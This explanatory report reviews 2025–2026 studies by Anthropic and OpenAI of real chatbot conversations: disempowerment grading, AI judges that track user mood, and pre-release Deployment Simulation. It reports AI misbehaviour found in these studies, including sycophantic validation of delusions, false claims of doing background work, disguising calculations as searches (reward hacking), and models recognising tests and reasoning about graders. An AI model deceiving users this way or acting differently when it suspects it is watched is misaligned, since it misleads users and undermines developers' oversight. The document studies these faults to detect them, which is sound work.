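In 2026, Anthropic gave limited access to groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The groups designed their own studies, each of about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The Stanford group found that in more than half of its sample, people gave Claude tasks that affect others or are hard to undo. They were most likely to do so when they wanted professional guidance, especially on law or money.

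The researchers were free to publish results that embarrassed Anthropic. But Anthropic ran the analyses on its own servers, excluded business customers and reviewed the results before handing them over. In each study it removed or edited less than 5% of the clusters. It left most descriptions of misuse in place, but removed those that explained how users had evaded its safeguards. It then published the results the researchers had received.

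Anyone can therefore check what the three groups concluded from the clusters, or build a copy of Clio and test it on public conversations, as Annamalai and colleagues did. But nobody outside Anthropic can compare the published clusters with the conversations behind them, and Anthropic's own research staff usually can't either. Anthropic admits that this makes errors hard to catch.

The outside groups first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that they could read directly. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's data, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. Anthropic removed all the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that the question's poor wording had made the clusters misleading.

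## Anthropic's study of conversations that weaken users' own judgment

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) applied fixed questions to about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations to measure how often Claude weakens a user's own judgment. This harm breaks no rule, and the user may enjoy it. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic and two at the University of Toronto.

### Beliefs, values and actions

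Sharma and colleagues consider a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't match their values. They define values as lasting principles that guide someone across many situations. A conversation is disempowering if it moves the person toward any of these three conditions.

All three could happen to the man with the blood-pressure tablets:

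- **Reality distortion:** He says he would feel it if his blood pressure were high, and the chatbot assures him that he is right.
- **Value judgment distortion:** He asks whether his daughter is wrong to nag him about the tablets. The chatbot calls her controlling and tells him that his independence comes first. He accepts this, although he has always put his family first.
- **Action distortion:** He asks for a message telling her to stay out of it, sends it exactly as written, and later feels that it didn't sound like him.

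The definition leaves out some things people worry about. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because they have GPS has lost a skill, but the loss doesn't distort their beliefs or values. Deferring to a doctor isn't disempowering either, if the doctor acts in what the patient considers their best interests.

The researchers could rarely tell from a chat log what a person's deeper values were or what they did next, so they mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to one of these harms. They called the harm actualized only if the text contained evidence of it, such as a user regretting a message Claude had drafted.

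The researchers graded each kind of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. Reality distortion ranges from mild, such as failing to correct a minor error, to severe, such as confirming a delusion. The other two scales depend more on the user, and a conversation is graded severe when someone systematically hands over their moral judgments or many of their decisions. The researchers also graded four "amplifying factors" that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability, such as being in a crisis.

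### How the conversations were graded

The sample contained 1,499,397 randomly chosen consumer conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed those that were clearly irrelevant, such as routine programming. It also removed conversations with malicious users, because Claude should not empower them. That left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35% of the sample. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded these on all seven scales and summarized the relevant behavior. Clio's clustering method then turned the summaries into descriptions of common patterns.

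The researchers did not read the conversations in this sample. To check Opus's grading, they used conversations that users had shared with Anthropic by pressing a rating button. One person graded 50 of these, all in English, on each of the seven scales. Opus matched 74% of the resulting 350 grades and came within one level on 96%.

Matching within one level 96% of the time is less impressive than it sounds, because there are only four levels. A grader that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every grade except "severe." The researchers also deliberately included extra conversations that looked severe, so the test doesn't show how often Opus would mistakenly grade an ordinary conversation as severe. Opus found severe potential for reality distortion in about 1,140 conversations. If it wrongly gave that grade to 0.5% of the conversations it read (a hypothetical rate), about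 550 of those 1,140 would be false alarms.

The screening also filters out some real cases. In a test on 5,000 rated conversations, Haiku removed about 12% of those that Opus graded moderate or severe on at least one scale.

### How common it was

These rates come from *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026), Anthropic's account of the study. The last column assumes a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, a figure Sharma and colleagues chose for illustration.

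| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Severe cases expected a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 76,000 |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | 48,000 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 17,000 |

These are shares of conversations, not users. One conversation can appear in several rows, and one person can have several such conversations, so the last column doesn't add up to a number of people. About 1 in 300 conversations involved a severely vulnerable user, which would be 300,000 conversations a day.

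The rates varied by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind. The rate was about 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which came up in about 40% of conversations. A chatbot that behaved exactly like Claude but had more conversations about relationships and fewer about software would therefore have a higher overall rate.

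In the reality distortion cases, Claude mostly agreed with what the user already believed, often about what another person was thinking or feeling, and rarely invented anything. In some conversations it answered claims of surveillance and stalking with words like "CONFIRMED," and the claims grew as the conversation went on. In one cluster of action distortion cases, users asked what to say before nearly every message to someone they were attracted to. Claude supplied the wording, the emojis and advice on how many hours to wait before replying.

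Opus detected evidence of actualized reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, of actualized action distortion in 0.018%, and of actualized value judgment distortion in none. Some users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of false beliefs that Claude had validated. The researchers consider these figures lower bounds, because someone who regrets a message may never return to tell the chatbot. They are probably right that some cases were missed, but false positives would inflate the figures, and the researchers had checked these classifiers on only a handful of real examples.

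### Why users rated these conversations highly

Sharma and colleagues also graded 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up to about 80% of these conversations overall, and to a higher share of those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. This was true for all three kinds of disempowerment potential and across topics.

Users liked these conversations more than average, so a developer that looks for problems in a batch of thumbs-down conversations will find fewer of them than in a random batch of the same size. For this harm, the developer would do better to read conversations at random. If it used approval to choose between two versions of a model, as OpenAI did before its April 2025 update, this harm could count in favor of the worse version.

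Anthropic reports that the pattern reversed for actualized value judgment and action distortion, which users rated below average. Users who had adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings. This result follows partly from the grading instructions. An action counts as actualized distortion only if the user expresses regret or something close to it, and people who regret following advice seldom give it a thumbs-up. The signs of actualized reality distortion, however, include thanking the chatbot for opening one's eyes. The classifier for value judgments is weaker still, because the researchers had found no real case to test it on. The ratings do suggest that people mark down harm they have recognized, but they are little help in identifying false beliefs that users still hold.

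The high ratings don't prove that people want to be misled, because users rated whole conversations and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. Some may also have had good reasons to want a firm instruction. In one invented example from the paper, a tired user who hasn't eaten by early afternoon asks the AI to decide what to do next. Both sample answers tell the user to eat and then return to work. The researchers preferred the one that added that the user knew their own situation best. They classed the other, which gave orders, as supporting disempowerment, though many hungry people would choose it.

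That example came from a test of a preference model, which scores answers during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering reply, and kept the 360 that seemed most likely to get one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then answered each 32 times. Choosing the answers with the best scores made disempowering replies neither much more nor much less common. This preference model was therefore safer than raw approval, but training on its scores probably wouldn't correct a model that already gave such replies.

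### The rise during 2025

Anthropic deletes most conversations too soon to compare them over a year, so the researchers used conversations that users had rated, which it keeps for longer. The share of these with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June, though it stayed below 10%. The share with a thumbs-up also rose, from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, so anyone tracking only approval would have concluded that the conversations were improving.

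The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. But it was gradual, over several months, so Sharma and colleagues doubt that the new models alone explain it. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles or ask for advice. Anthropic also says that sycophantic behavior has declined with each generation of its models, which makes it harder to attribute the whole increase to the models.

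The people who rate conversations may have changed too. Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 conversations rated in a month, or 2%, have disempowerment potential. If Claude then gets better at programming and 4,000 users no longer have a failed task to complain about, the same 200 conversations make up 3.3% of the total. The researchers found that rates also rose within the riskiest topics, so the shrinking share of programming conversations can't be the whole explanation. However, the same thing could have happened within a topic if, for example, fewer people complained about wrong medical facts. Giving the old and new models identical conversations would have helped separate changes in Claude from changes in its users, but this study only observed conversations that users chose to rate.

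### What the text leaves out

Futurism's *New Study Examines How Often AI Psychosis Actually Happens* reported that 1 in 1,300 conversations "led to" reality distortion, which is a stronger claim than the researchers made. The article later says that nobody knows how many cases caused real harm.

Opus also could not check what users said about their lives, so the study can measure how confidently Claude spoke but often not whether it was wrong. If a woman describes her husband's behavior and Claude firmly calls it abuse, Opus may grade the answer as distorting because Claude sounds certain after hearing only one side. Her account may still be accurate, and a more balanced answer could then have done her more harm.

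The clusters showed some classification mistakes. The authority classifier was meant to find people who treated Claude as their superior, but it also flagged many who made Claude call *them* "Master." Sharma and colleagues say their figures give a broad picture, not precise estimates.

Reading conversations one at a time also hides slow changes. Someone who starts a new chat for every small decision could let Claude decide much of their life without any single conversation looking severe. The results cover only Claude, although the researchers published their grading instructions so that other developers could run the same analysis.

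### Anthropic's response

Anthropic argues that users actively asked Claude what to do, and that Claude obliged rather than manipulated them. The company concludes that reducing sycophancy is necessary but won't be enough. It says its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and could miss patterns that develop over time, so it proposes studying users across many conversations. It also proposes teaching people to notice when they are giving up their own judgment.

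The study gives some reason to doubt that teaching users will do much by itself. In a cluster of people who described Claude as their only or main emotional outlet, about half called the habit a problem but continued it. Anthropic nevertheless introduced a feature in July 2026 that helps users reflect on how they use Claude.

Sharma has since left the company. His resignation letter described the project as one of his last and as an effort to understand how AI could "distort our humanity," according to NDTV's *What Mrinak Sharma Was Working On Before Quitting Anthropic*. ICML, a machine learning conference, included *Who's in Charge?* among its 2026 posters.

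The researchers had called for interviews and randomized trials. In December 2026, Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* described a study of about 2,000 Claude users. Their well-being tended to be more closely linked to how they approached AI, including how deliberately they used it, than to how much they used Claude. A developer that looked only for heavy users could therefore miss many people who were struggling. But the link doesn't show which came first, because people who are already doing well may find it easier to use a chatbot deliberately.

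## OpenAI's AI judges: finding unknown faults from users' reactions

Sharma and colleagues chose which harm to measure before they looked at the data, whereas OpenAI has tried searching for faults that nobody had thought to list. Hannah Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had AI judges look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse and then assess whether ChatGPT had caused the change. She assumes that when a model fails people, they react in ways that reveal the failure, sometimes without noticing it.

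### How the method works

The judges are reasoning models that read stored conversations from users whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. A judge first looks for a decline in the user's mood. They may complain outright, or may ask for advice about a difficult situation and sound more discouraged after each reply.

The judge then considers whether ChatGPT did anything wrong that could explain the change, since people get upset for many reasons. Someone in a dispute with a landlord, for example, may grow angrier with every message even though ChatGPT's advice is sound. If the judge finds a fault, it explains what went wrong, quotes the evidence and rates the severity on a scale from 0 (no fault) to 7 (the worst). Models then cluster the diagnoses so that staff can see which faults recur.

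Users' mood only determines which conversations the judges inspect. Sheahan writes that OpenAI doesn't use mood as a training target, and the sycophantic April 2025 update is a good reason not to.

Unlike ratings, mood can be gathered without asking people to press a button. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 software developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. A language model detected feelings, mostly negative, in about 8% of the developers' messages, while the developers rated only 0.6% of the assistant's replies. The model often misclassified pasted error messages as anger, so the researchers had to separate the developers' own words from computer output.

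### Two faults that the answer alone would have hidden

In one of Sheahan's examples, ChatGPT promised to do some work in the background and said when it would be ready, though it couldn't work in the background. The user waited for hours, told it to go faster and asked where the work was. ChatGPT contradicted its earlier reports of progress and eventually admitted it couldn't do the job.

On its own, the first promise looked like a polite, helpful reply. The judge identified it as false from the contradictions that emerged because the user kept asking. An honest reply would also have disappointed the user, only sooner, so training ChatGPT to avoid disappointing people might have made such promises more common.

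In another example, a user asked ChatGPT to delete certain data with an Excel macro, a small program that automates work in a spreadsheet. The user didn't make clear whether to delete entire rows or only the cells in some columns. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows, without asking which the user meant or suggesting a backup. The user ran it and reported, with surprise and annoyance, that all their data was gone.

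The same code would have suited someone who wanted to delete the rows, so an engineer who only tested whether it ran would have found nothing wrong. Sheahan classes the mistake as a minor violation of the Model Spec, under which ChatGPT should ask clarifying questions when appropriate, but the user's reaction showed that it had caused a serious loss.

Seeing the outcome can also bias an AI judge. A judge shown the user's report of the lost data may mark an answer as faulty even if it looked reasonable when ChatGPT gave it. OpenAI could test for this by giving a second judge the same conversation without the user's reaction.

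### What "twice as likely" means

Sheahan's main finding is that conversations with worsening mood were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec. She doesn't give the two rates, which could be 2% and 1%, or 40% and 20%. In the first case, 98 of every 100 conversations the judges selected would contain no violation. In the second, ChatGPT would be breaking its rules in at least a fifth of conversations.

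OpenAI's published test results don't measure how often its models break the Model Spec in ordinary use. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports that GPT-4o complied with the Spec on 72% of 596 test prompts, and GPT-5 Thinking on 89%. But researchers wrote those prompts to cover every part of the Spec, and didn't weight them by how often such situations arise.

The ratio does allow one useful calculation. Suppose mood worsens in a share *s* of conversations, and that violations are twice as common in these as in the rest. The share of all violations that the method can reach is then

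2*s* / (1 + *s*).

If mood worsens in 10% of conversations (an assumed figure), the method can find at most 18% of the violations, whatever the underlying violation rate. The other 82% are in conversations the judges never inspect.

The ratio also doesn't show that the violations upset anyone. Nam and colleagues found that conversations with negative feeling averaged about ten user messages, compared with about four for neutral ones, and longer conversations have more chances for a violation. If every reply had a 1% chance of containing a violation, 9.6% of ten-reply conversations and 3.9% of four-reply conversations would contain at least one. The ratio would be more than two even if users' feelings had nothing to do with the violations. Sheahan does not report comparing conversations of equal length. A complaint may also help the judge detect a violation it would miss in a calm conversation,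 which would inflate the ratio further.

These doubts matter fairly little for finding examples, since the method still yields about twice as many violations per conversation read, but they matter much more for estimating how common a fault is. Sheahan published seven examples but no cluster sizes. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* notes that it can be hard to know whether an incident is isolated or a sign of a wider problem.

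### Testing the judges

Sheahan first checked whether the method could find known differences between models. Using only the text of conversations, the method indicated that GPT-5's faults were more likely than GPT-4o's to involve its tone, which matched users' complaints that the newer model was less warm. GPT-5 also made fewer untrue statements and dealt better with requests that broke OpenAI's content policies. GPT-5.1 improved on GPT-5 in following instructions, conversational flow, honesty and correctness. The differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

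These results are good evidence that the judges respond to real differences between models, but weaker evidence that they can find unknown faults, because Sheahan had to know the results beforehand to recognize them as correct.

She also compared three OpenAI models as judges on conversations that human experts had labeled. GPT-5 did better than o3, and o3 did better than o1. The more capable judges gave severity scores closer to the experts' and had higher F1 scores. F1 combines precision and recall:

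F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Most of the improvement came from recall. Sheahan concludes that o1, then about a year old, hadn't been good enough for this work.

Her test set mixed real conversations with ones written by people trying to provoke bad behavior, and she deliberately included a higher proportion of faults than real traffic contains. Precision can be far higher on such a test than in actual use. The table shows this for a hypothetical judge that finds 80% of faults and wrongly flags 5% of conversations without faults.

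| Conversations that the imaginary judge reads | Share with a fault | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test set rich in faults | 50% | 94% | 0.86 |
| Real conversations with worsening mood | 2% | 25% | 0.38 |
| Other real conversations | 1% | 14% | 0.24 |

Selecting conversations by the user's mood helps, but three out of four flags are still wrong, and the share could be higher if the judge is more likely to wrongly flag ChatGPT's answers when the user is upset. Real judges can also raise false alarms much more often than this one. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of AI agents with memory, a person checked a Claude judge's verdicts on 855 answers. The judge caught 175 of the 177 unsafe answers but also flagged 112 safe ones, so 61% of its flags were correct. If only 1% of answers were unsafe and its error rates stayed the same, about 6% of its flags would be correct.

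### What independent tests found

In the spring of 2026, Norman, Rivera and Hughes tested 21 AI judges on three public benchmarks in *Reliability without Validity*. Their results partly support Sheahan's claim that judges improve as models do. On questions with objectively correct answers, OpenAI's judges rose from a Cohen's kappa of 0.31 for GPT-4o to 0.49 for GPT-4.1 and 0.61 for GPT-5.4, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On a benchmark of human preferences between answers, all three models scored about 0.45.

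Sheahan's judges need both kinds of skill, because they must decide questions of fact, such as whether ChatGPT can work in the background, and questions that are partly matters of taste, such as whether it nagged someone. In one of her examples, ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row with the same offer of help, until the user told it to stop. Better models may improve a lot on the factual questions but hardly at all on questions of taste. However, Norman and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning in their judges. Sheahan's method relies on that reasoning, so her judges might do better.

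They also found that a judge can be consistent without being right. The small model Qwen 3 8B almost always gave the same verdict when asked again, yet it strongly favored answers based on their position in the prompt. Asking a judge several times and taking the middle score, as Guo and Wolfe do, removes some random variation but not this kind of bias.

A judge's reliability also depends on the type of harm. For *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), government researchers in Canada and Singapore gave six judges, mostly small or older models, answers to questions about violence and about regulated fields such as finance. They found the judges fairly reliable on violence but unreliable on regulated advice. Claude Haiku 4.5, unlike the other judges, called most of the answers about regulated fields unsafe.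 Advice about stopping blood-pressure tablets is closer to regulated advice than to violence, so the developer might get a different verdict from each judge it tried.

Judges may also fail to apply the rules they are given. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges safety policies that differed from the standards they had learned in training. The judges mostly kept to their old standards, though they were better at using new facts, such as the meaning of a recent slang word. So a company that revises its rules, as OpenAI does with the Model Spec, can't assume that a judge given the new text will apply it.

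### Faults that upset nobody

Selecting conversations by the user's mood misses people who are happy with a bad answer, such as the man with the blood-pressure tablets. Approval can also be a warning sign, as in Anthropic's study. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, examined public chatbot logs and found that people tended to praise a model for complying with improper requests.

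The method can also miss harm to other people. One of Sheahan's users wanted to make a girl cry, and ChatGPT suggested increasingly aggressive tactics. The judges found the conversation because the user became anxious about getting a reply from her. If she had replied promptly, the user might have been delighted, and the judges might have missed the conversation.

Another user asked ChatGPT to improve a message begging someone for a gift card, a common request in romance scams. The message described its sender's distress, which the judge took as a sign that the user was upset. Sheahan calls this "a fortunate catch," as the judge would have missed a scammer who wrote calmly.

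Users often don't react openly when an AI model fails. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 assess 100,000 English conversations with older versions of ChatGPT, using notes that three AI models had made on each one. Claude found failures in 63% of the conversations. The user gave no open sign of a problem in 79% of these failures, and only 12% were clearly visible. Often the user abandoned the conversation or accepted a confident but wrong answer.

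These figures also come from AI judges, and they partly reflect how short the conversations were. In 63% of the sample, the user sent only one message, so they had no chance to react. In longer conversations, the share of failures without an open sign was lower, at 50%. Sheahan's judges look for subtler signs than complaints, so they might catch some of these failures, but they can't infer the mood of someone who never writes back. Google developers who stopped using the assistant had expressed somewhat more negative feeling beforehand, but the correlation was only 0.15.

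A developer can reduce these blind spots by also having judges read a random sample of conversations. OpenAI has since introduced another way to select conversations, called LASER, which combines simple statistical classifiers with reasoning models to choose those useful for safety evaluation.

### When the judge has the same fault

Random sampling doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistake as the model it is judging. In Sheahan's test, the best judge was GPT-5, which had also written some of the answers. The experts' labels gave her an outside check, but experts can't label millions of ordinary conversations.

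Several studies have found that judges prefer answers from their own family of models, though there is some evidence against such favoritism. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate sets of story requirements that carried no trace of any model's writing style. When the judges didn't know which model had chosen a set, they no longer favored their own choices. Labeling a set as the judge's own raised its score, even when the label was false. Hiding which model wrote an answer should therefore help, although a real conversation still contains the model's style.

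Errors that AI judges share are harder to remove. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites research on more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Using a competitor's model as a second judge may therefore add less independence than it seems to. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that AI judges' ratings of a model's behavior tended to match the model's description of itself, a bias that human raters did not have. Because the AI judges shared this bias, averaging their ratings would not have removed it.

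A user's reaction can supply information that neither model has. In another of Sheahan's examples, someone who had just felt a strong earthquake asked where it was centered. ChatGPT relied on outdated sources, described a different earthquake, and insisted that there was no evidence of a recent one nearby. The user kept objecting, and the judge detected that the sources were wrong. Someone asking about an earthquake in another country might have accepted the same answer, and the judge would have had no objection to use as evidence.

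## Deployment Simulation: replaying old conversations to forecast a new model's faults

Sheahan's judges can find a fault only after users have encountered it. In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and other OpenAI researchers published *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which describes a way to look for faults before a new model is released. The method, Deployment Simulation, takes real conversations that people had with an older model, has the new model answer them, and counts the bad answers. The paper treats this count as a forecast that the company can check after release. Ordinary safety tests, such as OpenAI's test on suicide and self-harm, can't supply such a forecast because their questions are deliberately hard.

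### How a replay works

Suppose OpenAI is about to replace the model that congratulated the man on stopping his blood-pressure tablets. Researchers draw a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations, including one from him. Software removes account links and identifying details. The researchers cut the conversation off after his message, removing the old model's reply, and have the new model write a reply that the man never sees.

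AI judges then read the new replies, first looking for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet. The researchers add any important ones to the list, finalize the judges' instructions for each listed fault, and count how many replies contain each one. After release, the same judges apply the same instructions to the new model's real replies.

In an invented example, judges read 200,000 simulated replies and find 20 that falsely promise to work in the background. The forecast is therefore 10 such promises per 100,000 replies. If the rate in real use turns out to be 15, the forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, and the same is true if the real rate is 6.67:

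error = the larger of (forecast ÷ actual) and (actual ÷ forecast).

A perfect forecast has an error of 1. But if the judges miss half of the false promises both before and after release, the forecast can look perfect even though the true rate is twice the measured rate.

The method has one clear advantage over ratings and mood, which is that it doesn't depend on whether the man liked his answer. But it can miss a fault that nobody has listed. The study tracked 20 kinds of fault, including hate, help with violent crime, lying about tools and reinforcing delusions. None was specifically about agreeing with a user who is making a mistake, so a sycophantic reply about the tablets might be counted as concealing uncertainty, or might be missed unless the open search found it.

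### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All were with the "Thinking" versions of these models, which reason in writing before they answer. The researchers excluded temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic, and anyone who had opted out of letting OpenAI use their data to improve its models. For technical reasons, they also excluded conversations with attached files.

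The team made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact. For GPT-5.4, they publicly registered their forecasts and the rules for scoring them on March 6, 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered final forecasts on April 20, when the model was already in use, so OpenAI didn't have these when it decided to release the model. According to the paper, nobody on the team looked at the real results until the next day.

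OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. This table compares some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts with what happened, in rates per 100,000 replies.

| Fault | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 times |
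| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 times |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 times |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 times |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3 times |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 times |

The rate of lying about tools more than tripled between the two models, and the simulation predicted that increase almost exactly. It also predicted that the rate of fabricated facts would halve, but that rate rose.

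Across 60 forecasts for three models, the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because some faults are hundreds of times more common than others. Anyone who knew that models fabricate facts far more often than they praise extremists could have produced a high correlation without simulating anything.

A fairer test is to compare the simulation with simpler methods, and Williams and colleagues used two. The first was OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts," a set of real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. OpenAI uses results from tests on this set in its release decisions. The second was to assume that each fault would be as common as in the previous model.

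| Comparison | Faults whose rate changed by at least 1.5 times | Faults that changed less | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation predicted whether the rate would rise or fall | 12 of 13 | 8 of 14 | 20 of 27 |
| Challenging Prompts predicted whether it would rise or fall | 7 of 13 | 9 of 14 | 16 of 27 |
| Simulation's rate for GPT-5.4 beat the estimate from Challenging Prompts | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 6 of 9 |
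| Simulation's rate for GPT-5.4 beat GPT-5.2's old rate | 8 of 11 | 3 of 9 | 11 of 20 |

The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the top left result as 92% for the simulation against 54% for the Challenging Prompts. Those percentages come from only 13 cases, just four of them for GPT-5.4, the model with blind forecasts. The simulation got all four right. The Challenging Prompts missed six cases, including three on extremism. Every model had a perfect score on the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change, which counted as wrong.

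The estimates of exact rates from the Challenging Prompts were also a weak baseline. To turn a score on these prompts into a rate in real use, the researchers fitted a line for each fault to the results of three earlier models, which is very little data for predicting the rate of a fourth.

The researchers had registered a prediction that the simulation would do better on average than assuming nothing would change, but the results did not support it. In the other registered comparison, the simulation did better than the Challenging Prompts. The researchers don't call that result a confirmation, because they had corrected a mistake in the Challenging Prompts baseline after seeing the real rates.

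OpenAI reasonably argues that large changes matter most, and the simulation did best on those. But nobody knows before release which faults will change a lot. A developer learns little from a forecast of a small rise, because the simulation predicted the direction of small changes about as well as chance. A forecast that a fault will triple deserves attention if the developer can rule out an error in the simulation.

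### Calculator hacking

The largest error in the table is for calculator hacking, OpenAI's name for a fault that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its browser tool as a calculator but presented this as a search. Asked for 17% of 2,340, for example, it might enter the calculation in the browser and behave as if it had looked up the answer. The answer could be correct, but the user would wrongly believe that it came from a source. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to do something that scores well in training but isn't what its developers wanted.

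Nobody had thought to list this fault in advance, so it tests whether an open search can find new ones. Williams and colleagues report that a search of GPT-5.1's simulated replies "would have surfaced" it before release. But OpenAI ran the simulation after real users had encountered the fault and the company knew about it. The fault was also unusually common, which made it easier to find. The researchers call the result limited evidence. The fault is the only new kind of misalignment they know of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. Their search detected no new kind in GPT-5.4, so that model didn't test whether the method can find one.

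The forecast for GPT-5.4 was much less accurate. The simulation suggested that calculator hacking had fallen from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but it had more than tripled. A developer who trusted the forecast might have stopped working on the problem.

### Unfaithful simulations and changing users

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real service. For instance, a simulated web search may return different pages than a real one. The forecast can also be wrong because people write different things to the new model than to the old one.

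Williams and colleagues separated these errors by running GPT-5.4 on two sets of conversations. GPT-5.4 first answered its own users' messages again, so any difference between the simulated rate and its real rate came from the simulation. It also answered messages that people had sent to GPT-5.2, and the difference between the two simulated rates came from the difference in messages.

The errors can partly cancel out, so a forecast can be good even when the simulation is poor. Suppose a fault's real rate is 12 per 100,000 replies. The simulation finds 8 when it uses the new model's conversations and 10 when it uses the old model's. The simulation makes the estimate too low by a factor of 1.5, but the change in users raises it by a factor of 1.25, so the forecast of 10 is too low by a factor of only 1.2.

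Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. Without them, the worst remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI considers this good news, because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will do. One suspected cause of the errors was that the researchers ran the model through different software from the real ChatGPT. They have since corrected this.

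Users' behavior may still matter more than these results suggest. The four models were close relatives, released within seven months, and people probably used them in similar ways. Even so, the rate of a fault often varied more from week to week under one model than between models. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions during that time, which could also have caused the variation, but the researchers concluded that they should probably have replayed only the most recent conversations.

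The simulation also stops after one reply. Everything before that reply comes from a conversation with the old model, so the simulation can't show how the new model would influence a user over 50 messages. In early experiments, the researchers found that simulating more replies didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts. But harms such as emotional reliance develop slowly, and for that category the simulation predicted a slight fall when the real rate rose two and a half times. Other flaws in the simulation may explain that error, but a one-reply test is likely to underestimate this kind of fault.

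### Whether a model can recognize a test

Models sometimes recognize that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This can make test results misleading, because a model may behave better when it suspects a test than it does with real users. Replaying real conversations should reduce the problem, because real users wrote the messages.

The researchers measured this for GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each finished conversation and judged whether it was real or a test. An AI monitor looked for statements in the model's written reasoning that someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Another monitor looked for metagaming, which is any reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the model.

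| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% in alignment tests; none in capability tests |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

The traditional tests were easy to recognize. Many looked like exam questions or asked for a file called `solution.py`. The real conversations that the judge mistook for tests often came from people doing schoolwork or trying out what ChatGPT could do.

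These figures support the method, but the comparison favored it. GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations, so the earlier replies were in its own style, which wouldn't be true for a new model. The comparison also left out the Challenging Prompts, the tests that the simulation was measured against earlier. Like the simulation, they come from real conversations, and OpenAI says such tests don't have this weakness.

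### Simulating tools for coding agents

Replaying a chat is fairly simple, but a coding agent's task is harder to replay because the agent may open files, run programs and send requests to other computers hundreds of times, and each step depends on the results of earlier ones. Researchers can't let an untested model repeat the work on live systems, because it might delete data or leak secrets.

OpenAI therefore has another language model simulate the tools. If the agent tries to read a file, the simulator returns what the file would probably have contained. Williams and colleagues tested the approach on about 120,000 records of work that OpenAI's employees had done with Codex, the company's coding agent. Before GPT-5.5's release, they used records from GPT-5.4 to estimate how GPT-5.5 would behave inside the company.

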